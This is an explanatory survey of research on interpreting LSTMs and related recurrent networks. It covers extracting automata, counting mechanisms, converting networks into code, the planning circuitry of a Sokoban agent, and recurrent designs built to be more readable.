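This deals with much of Kolen's objection, since the program divides a region only when the network's classifications require it. Every counterexample is a sequence that the network classifies differently, and every state in the result reflects a difference in how the network treats actual sequences. But the two automata can agree with each other while both misrepresent the network.

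#### Results on small languages

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on GRUs trained on the seven Tomita languages, and it recovered the correct automaton each time in under two seconds. They also trained two-layer LSTMs on randomly generated languages. Each row of the table covers three LSTMs, and the method had 30 seconds to extract an automaton from each network. The last column shows how often the extracted automaton agreed with the network on random sequences of 1,000 symbols.

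| Units per layer | Symbols in alphabet | States in target automaton | States in extracted automata | Seconds | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 2.9 (average) | 99.90% |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 2.9 (average) | 93.46% |
| 500 | 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 11.8 (average) | 99.96% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 68, 59, 115 | 30, 30, 30 | 99.93% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 57, 5, 38 | 30, 7.7, 30 | 99.90% |
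| 500 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 30, 20.7, 19.0 | 99.90% |
| 50 | 3 | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 11.1 | 99.90% |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 10, 10, 11 | 7.6, 30, 7.7 | 99.96% |
| 500 | 3 | 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 30, 30, 30 | 93.43% |

The LSTMs with 500 units per layer carry 2,000 numbers from step to step, yet five states were enough to reproduce almost all the answers of six of them. At least for these languages, a large network can have a short explanation. The older box method did far worse on the same networks. For the 50-unit LSTMs with a three-letter alphabet, it had found more than 3,000 states after 50 seconds, and the unfinished automata could not process any test sequences of length 50.

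The automata extracted from some LSTMs trained on 5-state languages had dozens of states. Since every state reflects a real difference in the network's answers, these networks had probably learned something messier than the language they were trained on. The 2-state automaton in the second row is a different kind of failure, caused by the extraction program stopping too early.

#### Errors that testing had missed

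Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

The method never produced a usable automaton for this network, but the search did expose the network's mistakes. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to guessing.

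In another case, the program showed that an LSTM with 100% training and test accuracy had not learned the exact rule of its task. The network was trained to accept sequences with one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed an automaton for exactly this language after 9.5 seconds. The program kept searching for another 85 seconds and found that the network also accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. A person who had guessed the network's rule from its test results would therefore have been wrong. When the time ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of random sequences.

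High agreement on random sequences can also be misleading. Hardly any random string is a valid email address, so an automaton that rejects everything would agree with a good email classifier nearly all the time. When Weiss and colleagues tried the clustering method on the email network, it returned an automaton that rejected everything.

### How an LSTM counts

For an LSTM trained on balanced brackets, L* proposed a more regular series of wrong automata. The first ones handled only shallow nesting, and each counterexample led to an automaton that went one level deeper. By the end of the 400 seconds, the automaton handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training set. The steady growth suggested that the network was counting open brackets, which a finite automaton can do only up to a fixed limit.

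Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed how a single LSTM unit can count. Its forget and input gates stay fully open, and its candidate value is +1 for one symbol and −1 for another, so the cell-state update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$. The table traces such a unit through "aaabbb", with the output gate also open.

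| Symbol | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The cell returns to zero only if the numbers of a's and b's are equal. The rest of the network can easily distinguish zero from one in the hidden state, but 20 and 21 would be hard to distinguish because the tanh maps both to almost exactly 1. A second unit has to check that no "a" comes after a "b", since "abab" also returns the cell to zero.

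A GRU can't count this way because one gate controls both how much of the old value it keeps and how much of the new one it adds:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its previous state and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, with weights set by the gate $z_t$. Because $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\tilde{h}_t$ between −1 and 1, the state stays between −1 and 1. A GRU could fit a few counts into that range by setting its gates to precise intermediate values, but with limited precision it will run out of distinguishable values. An LSTM whose input gate always equals one minus its forget gate has the same limit, so counting beyond it depends on having two independent gates.

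Weiss and colleagues trained a 10-unit LSTM and a 10-unit GRU to accept sequences of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM remained correct up to 256 of each. The GRU made mistakes within its training range, accepting sequences with one extra b once there were more than 38 a's. On a test set with up to about 200 of each letter, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

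Plots of the LSTM's cell state clearly showed the counting, but the researchers found the GRU's behaviour much harder to interpret. The LSTM's counter was slightly inaccurate because its gates weren't completely open. If a unit adds 0.99 for every "a" and subtracts 0.98 for every "b", its count will be off by one after about 100 pairs. Describing the unit as a counter would be right about the mechanism but wrong about the network's answers on very long sequences.

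#### What counting means for a finite-state description

Any LSTM on a real computer is technically a finite automaton, since its memory can hold only finitely many values. A cell state stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones only up to 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes it. An exact automaton for that counter would need millions of states, one for each count, but a program can describe it in a line as "add one, subtract one, check for zero". An extracted automaton can therefore be enormous even when a short program would describe the same behavior.

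This may also explain a disagreement between theorists. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which fits the experiments above. It makes the same claim about simple recurrent networks with the ReLU function (which turns negative numbers into zero), but Weiss and colleagues say those networks can count. The two papers probably use "finite precision" in different senses, with one fixing the set of values a unit can take and the other letting a counter keep growing.

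### Weighted automata for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to words, so a machine that only accepts or rejects can't replace it. A weighted automaton can produce numbers instead. Marzouk defines it as a vector $q$ that each symbol multiplies by its own matrix, with a fixed vector $\beta$ to turn the result into an output:

$$q_t = A_{w_t} q_{t-1}, \qquad \text{output} = \beta^\top q_t$$

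A version whose outputs are proper probabilities is equivalent to a hidden Markov model.

Weighted automata can count with very few numbers. Let $q$ hold the current count and a constant 1, and use these matrices for "a" and "b":

$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from (0, 1), the vector becomes (3, 1) after "aaa" and returns to (0, 1) after "aaabbb".

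A weighted automaton has a separate matrix for each word, so it can also overwrite its memory, which the single linear rule for sentiment cannot do. The matrix for "boy" could replace the stored grammatical number with "singular", while the matrix for "near" could leave it unchanged. Weighted automata are therefore a promising replacement for an LSTM language model, in which words determine what stays in memory.

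It is less clear whether a person could understand the replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a vector of 100 numbers, the weighted automaton's matrices would have 500 million entries, so it might be no easier to read than the LSTM, even if it matched the LSTM's probabilities closely.

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted finite-state machines from a recurrent network trained on a language prediction task. Their algorithm does not use the network's weights or architecture, so in principle it could also be applied to an LSTM.

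### Turning a network into Python code

Programs can express counters and arithmetic far more compactly than finite automata can. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. These networks have no gates and use small feedforward ReLU networks to update their state and compute their output.

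For each task, MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then simplifies the network's weights in ways that shouldn't affect its answers, and collects the network's hidden states as it runs. On the simplest tasks, these states form tight clusters or a regular lattice, so MIPS can label each state with a few bits or integers. It then represents the network as a lookup table that gives the next state's label for each current label and input, and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

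For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program was the method of addition taught in school, and the researchers used a formal verification tool to prove that it works for any two binary numbers. This is a stronger guarantee than any test set could give, although it covers the program and not the original network.

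Exact code can still be hard to understand. Without the simplification step, MIPS turned a network that adds the last five numbers into a program full of constants such as 190 and 483. After simplification, the program stored five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed any task on which the networks failed to reach 100% accuracy, so this success rate of 52% applies only to networks that had solved their task perfectly. Some families of tasks show where the method began to fail:

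| Task | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Say whether the number of recent 1s is odd | Last 2 or 3 bits | Last 4 bits |
| Keep a running total modulo a number | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
| Add up recent numbers | Last 2 to 7 numbers | None |

MIPS could handle sums of the last seven numbers, so a longer memory did not by itself make it fail. It failed when the rule was nonlinear and had more cases to distinguish. Michaud and colleagues report that noise sometimes put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and these were enough to keep MIPS from finding a formula. Other networks, such as those that tracked which number had occurred most often, stored information as continuous quantities that don't fall into separate clusters.

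MIPS has not been shown to work on LSTMs, and part of it would need redesigning. Its simplification step mixes the units' values to find simpler coordinates. In an LSTM every unit has its own gates, so mixing the units would change what the gates do. However, the counting LSTMs kept each count in a single unit, so their states might need less simplification.

### From small alphabets to real data

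Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) liken automaton extraction to today's search for circuits in large language models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Scale is a problem for both. L* has to test every symbol in every state, which is manageable with the 38 characters of the email task. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each new state would require at least 50,000 membership queries. L* also has no tolerance for noise, so it treats every mistake the network makes as part of the language it has to learn.

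A flood model poses a more basic difficulty because its inputs are measurements, not symbols. To extract an automaton, the forecaster would first have to sort the weather into categories such as "heavy rain" and "light frost". Kolen's objection would then apply to the inputs as well as the states, since the automaton might depend on where she set the boundaries between categories. She could use Blair and Pollack's test by dividing the weather into finer categories and checking whether the automaton stopped growing.

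## How far has an LSTM-based agent that plans ahead been explained?

An agent that plays a puzzle game receives a whole board as its input at every step. On an open 8×8 grid, an agent and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and walls and targets multiply that number. An extraction method that treated each board as a separate symbol could not process them all. Researchers have instead worked out much of one such agent's algorithm from its network's memory and weights.

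The game is Sokoban, in which a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels are 10×10 grids with walls around the edge.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost a little for every step. The training was model-free, so the network had no built-in model of the game's rules and no search procedure. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers of 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times before every move, with each run called a tick.

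After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of the test levels and behaved as if it planned ahead. Although it had trained only on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still at the start of a level, the extra computation raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM didn't benefit from the extra time, and an agent built from ordinary LSTM layers solved only 74% of the standard levels. These results suggest planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce them.

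### What a convolutional LSTM shares with an ordinary one

A convolutional LSTM has the same cell state, hidden state and update rule as an ordinary one. The difference is in what feeds the gates. The units sit on a grid, and the gates at one square depend mainly on the 3×3 patch of squares around it, not on every unit in the layer. In the appendix to their paper, Guez and colleagues give the forget gate in nearly this form:

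$$f = \sigma(W_f * x + V_f * h^{below} + U_f * h^{previous} + b_f)$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, which slides a small table of weights, called a kernel, across the board. Here $x$ is the encoded board, $h^{below}$ is the hidden state of the layer below, and $h^{previous}$ is the layer's own hidden state one tick earlier. For the bottom layer, $h^{below}$ is the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. Each layer also gets a summary of the whole board, which lets information travel faster than one square at a time.

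A channel is a map of the board with one number per square, and the same weights apply to every square. The three layers have 96 channels and 9,600 units in total. The kernels that connect one layer to its own previous hidden state contain 36,864 weights, few enough for a researcher to realistically look through. An ordinary LSTM layer with the same number of units (3,200) would need about 41 million weights for these connections.

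Guez and colleagues used standard sigmoid gates. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the agent for two billion steps with a similar setup. Among other changes, they replaced the sigmoid on the output gate with a tanh, so the gate's value runs from −1 to 1 and can reverse the sign of the signal it multiplies. The most detailed explanation is of this retrained network.

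### Reading the plan with probes

Two teams looked for a plan inside the agent at about the same time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy and fitted linear probes to its cell state. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next enter it, and another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 values stored at that square, yet they did far better than probes applied to the board itself.

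The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the extra ticks.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90.1% to 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 56.2% to 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, it took the long way in about 30% of the walking trials and 4% to 32% of the pushing trials.

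Taufeeque and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Steering the network with this probe changed the agent's move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions was enough.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although every step lowers its score. When the researchers forced it to wait six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to improve its plan.

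The teams disagreed about how the agent makes its plan. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search that extends several routes at once from both ends. The 2024 team concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. Researchers have to look in the weights to find the process that builds the plan.

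### Channels that hold future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined those weights. They found that individual channels of the hidden state represent future moves, so they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
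| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave each square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave each square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The researchers call the first three groups path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

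The long-term channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose one box must soon move right across a square, and another must later move down across it. The long-term "down" channel stores the later move, while the short-term "right" channel keeps the input gate of the short-term "down" channel shut at that square. Once the first box has moved, the gate opens and the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel. Unit 1150 controls the gates of the number units in the language model in a similar way.

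### How the weights build a plan

A plan starts with kernels that detect objects and activate path channels beside the boxes and targets. Other kernels extend these short pieces of path. If the "right" channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, which is where a box pushed right would end up. The kernel therefore contains part of the game's rules, although the network learned them only from rewards. A backward kernel extends the path from the target towards the box.

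Turning kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue ahead. Targets and obstacles add negative values that stop the path from growing past them.

#### One small board

The grid below shows an idealised plan for pushing a box two squares down and two squares right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
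|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box, ↓ | | |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | |
| Row 3 | → | → | Target |

The "down" channel is active on the two squares with ↓, and the "right" channel on the two squares with →. Going right first and then down would be just as short. Taufeeque and colleagues built a board with two equally good routes like these and tracked the path channels as the agent chose a route. Step and tick numbers start at zero.

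| Time | What the path channels show |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Pieces of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" have similar values on the box's square |
| Following ticks | Both routes grow from the box and the target, and turning kernels carry them round the corners |
| Step 1, tick 2 | "Down" wins on the box's square |
| Step 2 | The route that starts with "right" fades |

The choice depends on kernels that make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others on the same square. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active.

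This result narrows the disagreement about search by showing that the network can hold two candidate routes at once and choose between them, which the 2024 study had not managed to show. But the routes compete through the strength of their activity on shared squares, and the network doesn't seem to calculate a total value for each plan.

#### Backing out of a dead end

On a 20×20 board, a path growing backwards from the target reached a fork, continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The output gate produced a strong negative value there, which a standard output gate could not have done. Because backward kernels had grown this path, the forward kernels, which work in the opposite direction, carried the negative value back along it towards the fork. This weakened the wrong branch until the other branch could take over.

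When the researchers made the negative values near the dead end positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test on similar cases from 512 levels, and the neighbouring part of the plan remained in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to competition between routes, which also uses negative values in the short-term channels.

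### Testing the explanation

If path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, erasing their stored values should hurt the agent more than erasing those of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the stored values of selected channels to zero and letting the network recalculate them from the current board. The channels could still respond to the board, but they lost anything planned earlier.

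| Stored values erased | Relative fall in solve rate | Approximate solve rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |
| Random 37 path channels | 41.3% | 45% |

The falls appear to be relative rather than in percentage points, because the paper elsewhere describes a network that solves nothing as having a 100% drop. The last column applies them to the network's original solve rate of 76.6% on medium-difficulty levels. The third row matters most because it shows that erasing path channels lowers the solve rate more than erasing the same number of other channels.

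On 10,000 moves, the researchers also edited channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the best probes from the 2024 study. The agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was. Edits to the channels that collect the next action from across the game board worked 99.7% of the time.

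If the network settles on whichever route connects first, it should sometimes choose a longer route over a shorter one. This surprising prediction is a harder test of the explanation. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route, but when that route was missing three squares and the shorter one still two, it chose the shorter.

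So the agent's usual preference for short routes comes from how quickly they connect, although training penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues see this as a harmless case of a learned goal differing from the training reward. They call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure on larger boards. The agent's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so they replaced those layers with a probe that reads the next action. On a 40×40 level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. Scaling up the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state made the plan reach further, and the agent solved the level without retraining. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but in the appendix 1.2 worked and 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop.

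### What is still unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues say they only partially reverse-engineered the network. The 21 unlabelled channels may not be the largest gap, because they are among the 37 whose stored values mattered relatively little. The labels on the other channels are also approximate. The researchers predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66 for box-movement channels, or about 44% of the variation, and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because their yes-or-no features can't represent a rejected route or a plan that is still forming.

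The clear patterns for extending a path are averages over many kernels. Most of the individual kernels the paper displays don't match the ideal pattern, and many are shifted or cover an extra square or two.

Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. The agent may push one box part of the way, switch to a second, then return to the first, and the researchers can't say how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also alter the plan for no apparent reason. The paper doesn't report running the described algorithm by itself to see how often it makes the same moves as the network.

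### Other training runs and other networks

To check whether their network was a special case, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic labelling method, they found 28 to 36 channels for future moves in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had kernels that extend plans, and most showed the same competition between directions. They report ablations and interventions only for the original network, so there is weaker evidence that these parts have the same effects in the others.

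In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues applied Bush and colleagues' probes to new convolutional LSTM agents that run their layers only once per move. An agent with four layers had more complete plans at first, but one with two layers caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. Plans that develop from move to move are therefore not unique to the original design. The probes don't show whether the new agents use the same kernels as the original.

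All these agents learned a game that rewards planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which looks for planning inside small language models, notes that the Sokoban work doesn't locate a planning circuit in a network trained only on ordinary text.

The agent also makes little use of the cell state, the memory that sets LSTMs apart. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gates with their average values at the first tick of every step, the solve rate fell by only 2.66%. Doing the same to the cell state reduced it by 21.28%. When they replaced the hidden state, the input gate, the output gate or the candidate value, the agent solved nothing. Most of the plan therefore passes from step to step through the hidden state. Guez and colleagues had earlier found that a gated version with no cell state played nearly as well, while a version with no gates was unstable.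 The number units in the language model, by contrast, rely on the forget gate and the cell state.

The grid made the channels much easier to label. After correcting for shifts of a square or two, the researchers could overlay each channel on the board and see which future moves it matched. The units of an ordinary LSTM have no positions on a grid. Someone studying the flood model could plot each of its 256 units over time, but would have to guess which quantity to compare each one with.

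## Is gated recurrence itself the source of the opacity?

There are four reasons to suspect that the design itself makes LSTMs hard to explain. First, in an LSTM without a grid like the Sokoban agent's, every gate depends on every unit in the layer, so nobody can fully describe one unit without describing the others. Second, gates multiply signals, so the effects of two inputs don't simply add up. Third, the network applies the same weights at every step, so a unit's role can change as the state around it changes. Fourth, the network compresses everything it has read into its current state, so a researcher can't look up what it kept from one particular word.

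These problems also make each other worse, because the memory sets the gates and the gates then change the memory, perhaps hundreds of times in one sequence. Explaining any single step therefore requires explaining the state it starts from.

### Which of these problems do other networks share?

Transformers multiply signals too, because attention multiplies each earlier word's signal by a weight computed from the words themselves. Levy and colleagues call the LSTM's memory a "cousin" of self-attention, because both compute weighted sums over the past. But an LSTM layer of 256 units has 256 weights for each input, one per unit, while an attention head has one weight per word. An LSTM's weight on an old input can only shrink over time, whereas attention can return to an old word at full strength.

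Units also depend on each other in networks without gated recurrence. In any fully connected layer, each neuron depends on all the neurons in the layer below. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) concludes from small transformers trained on nested brackets that explanations based on a single component can be unreliable. Equally good solutions can have many different attention patterns, so one pattern may reveal little about the algorithm.

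The way an LSTM reuses weights over time is more distinctive. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but a signal passes through each layer only once on its way to an output. In an LSTM, a layer's output goes back through the same weights at the next step. Recurrent networks without gates have this loop too, so it doesn't come from gating.

All recurrent networks also compress the past, while a transformer keeps separate vectors for earlier words. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) attributes the LSTM's poor predictions of rare words to limited storage. But compression also has an advantage for someone trying to explain the network, because everything from the past that can affect a later output is in the network's current state.

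The one remaining feature peculiar to gated recurrence is that the gates depend on the memory they control. Engineers can remove that dependence, so they can test how it affects both accuracy and readability.

### Networks built to be readable

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the gates and every other nonlinearity from the recurrence. Their network has a separate matrix and bias for each symbol, and the current symbol determines which pair it uses:

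$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

This is almost a weighted automaton, with a bias added at each step. Substituting each line into the next gives:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} \Big( \prod_{k=s+1}^{t} W_{x_k} \Big) b_{x_s}$$

The term for $s=0$ is the learned starting state, and later matrices multiply from the left. The output scores are also a linear function of $h_t$, so each earlier character adds an exact amount to the score of every possible next character. After "annual reve", the network favoured "n", as in "revenue". When the researchers left out the contributions from "annual", it favoured "r", as in "reverse".

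The table compares this network with an LSTM. The scores are in bits per character, or per pair of characters in the fourth row, and lower is better.

| Text | Approximate parameters | Switched network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Wikipedia | 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Wikipedia | 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Wikipedia, in character pairs | 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.4 |
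| Billion Word Benchmark | 41 million and 44 million | 1.36 | 1.1 |

The readable network matched the LSTM only at the largest size and on the small alphabet of 27 characters. With 729 character pairs, it fell short of the LSTM, and Foerster and colleagues suggest one reason is that the same number of parameters had to cover 27 times as many matrices. They leave large vocabularies and continuous inputs, like those of the flood model, to future work.

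They fully explained a switched network with 35 units trained on a small task, which was to track the nesting depth of two kinds of bracket and report each depth one step late. Because the network has no nonlinearity, they could describe its state in new coordinates without changing what it computes, which an LSTM's separate gates don't allow. In the new coordinates, an opening bracket moved a marker one place along a row and a closing bracket moved it back. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect.

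Even here, an exact sum doesn't settle which input is responsible for the output. Each character's matrix multiplies the contributions of all the characters before it, so changing a letter in the middle of a word changes what the earlier letters contribute. The design does guarantee that a character's contribution doesn't depend on anything before it.

The switched network was designed to be interpretable, but its readable equations didn't give it a simpler-looking state. On Wikipedia text, the variance in its state was spread more evenly across dimensions than in vanilla recurrent networks or GRUs. An analysis that looked for a few dominant directions, as the work on sentiment did, would have captured less of that variance.

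#### Restricting the states

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, keep the usual recurrent network but limit its hidden state. After an ordinary update produces a vector $u_t$, the network compares it with $k$ learned reference vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$, called centroids:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}$$

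The new hidden state is either one of the centroids, chosen with probability $\alpha_i$, or a mixture of them weighted by the $\alpha_i$. When the temperature $\tau$ is low, almost all the weight falls on one centroid. The hidden state then has about $k$ possible values, and a researcher can read an automaton directly from the transitions between them.

In one test, a GRU of this kind had ten centroids available for a Tomita language, but at low temperatures it used only as many as there are states in the smallest correct automaton. This answers much of Kolen's objection, because the network, not the observer, groups the states.

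The method explains less of an LSTM because it leaves the cell state unrestricted. Wang and colleagues observed that storage could move entirely from the hidden state to the cell state. They regard this as an improvement because it makes the network more like an automaton with external memory, and they report better results on sequences longer than those in training. But an automaton extracted from the hidden state would then omit what the cell stores, such as the number of open brackets.

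Other designs divide the memory. IMV-LSTM keeps a separate memory for each input variable, so a flood model could store the effects of rain and temperature separately. But snowmelt depends on both, so a later stage would have to combine them. Hybrids with hidden Markov models add a small set of readable states to an LSTM, which still handles whatever those states miss. *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (2025) presents a model for predicting the times and types of events. The model's linear recurrence gives researchers meaningful quantities to probe, but the paper acknowledges that the GRU inside it remains opaque.

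*NeuroView-RNN* (2022) reports that its redesigned recurrent networks, including an LSTM version, are about as accurate as standard ones. If that holds widely, many tasks don't require an opaque network. However, a redesigned network may solve a task differently from the LSTM it replaces.

### Gates that ignore the memory

A more direct test changes only the suspicious part. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, made this change for the sake of speed. An ordinary LSTM can't compute step 100 until it has finished step 99, because its gates need the previous hidden state. Their minLSTM computes the gates and the candidate from the current input alone. It also drops the output gate and the tanh functions, which leaves a single state vector:

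$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + b_i), \qquad \tilde{h}_t = W_h x_t + b_h$$

$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

One version also divides each gate by the sum of the two, so they add up to 1. On sequences of 4,096 items, a training step was 1,361 times faster than for an ordinary LSTM written in the same plain code.

Unrolling the update gives nearly the same sum as before:

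$$h_t = \Big( \prod_{k=1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{h}_j$$

The gates and candidates now depend only on the inputs. Once the inputs are fixed, they are constants, so $h_t$ is a linear function of $h_0$, or of the state at any other earlier step. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) makes the same point with the Jacobian, the table of effects from one state to the next. For a fixed input, this table has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so each unit's old value affects only its own new value. A researcher can therefore study the units of a single layer one at a time.

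In the three-step example, the first input's share of the final cell state was 0.36, but replacing that input could change the result by 0.61 because the later gates also changed. In a single minLSTM layer, the first input can't affect later gates, so both figures would be 0.36.

The second input's contribution is still ambiguous, because that input also sets the forget gate at its own step. Suppose a different second input had written nothing and left that gate at 1 instead of 0.9. The cell would have ended at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 instead of 0.635. The second input's effect is −0.065, but its own write accounts for only −0.025 of that. Removing the feedback reduces the disagreement between attribution rules, but some remains because of the multiplication.

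*The RNN Homunculus* shows that early inputs can still fade from gradient-based explanations because the gradient contains the product of all the later gates.

#### What the network loses

Feedback from the memory lets a network do things that a single minLSTM layer can't. Take the automaton that tracks whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s. Suppose one unit stores the value $e$ for Even and $o$ for Odd. Reading a 1 has to turn each value into the other. With $f$ for the forget gate and $b$ for the amount written, both of which depend only on the input, this requires:

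$$f e + b = o, \qquad f o + b = e$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $f = -1$, but a gate is never negative. An ordinary LSTM can avoid this problem because the amount it writes can depend on the value it already holds.

Adding layers restores some of the lost ability. The second layer receives the first layer's outputs, which contain information about the past, so its gates depend on the past again. Feng and colleagues tested this on a task that requires remembering certain items and ignoring the rest. Accuracy was 37.6% with one layer, 85.7% with two and 96.0% with three. The versions that performed well were therefore also the ones with gates that depended on earlier inputs. As in a transformer, this dependence runs from one layer to the next instead of around a loop.

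On text from Shakespeare, the minLSTM reached a test loss of 1.555, against 1.547 for a transformer. In 2018, Levy and colleagues compared ordinary LSTMs with versions changed in nearly the same way as the minLSTM. They removed the hidden state from the candidate, then from the gates as well, and separately tried a recurrent network with no gates.

| Task and measure | LSTM | Candidate ignores hidden state | Candidate and gates ignore it | No gates |
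|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words, medium model (perplexity, lower is better) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Predicting words, large model (perplexity, lower is better) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
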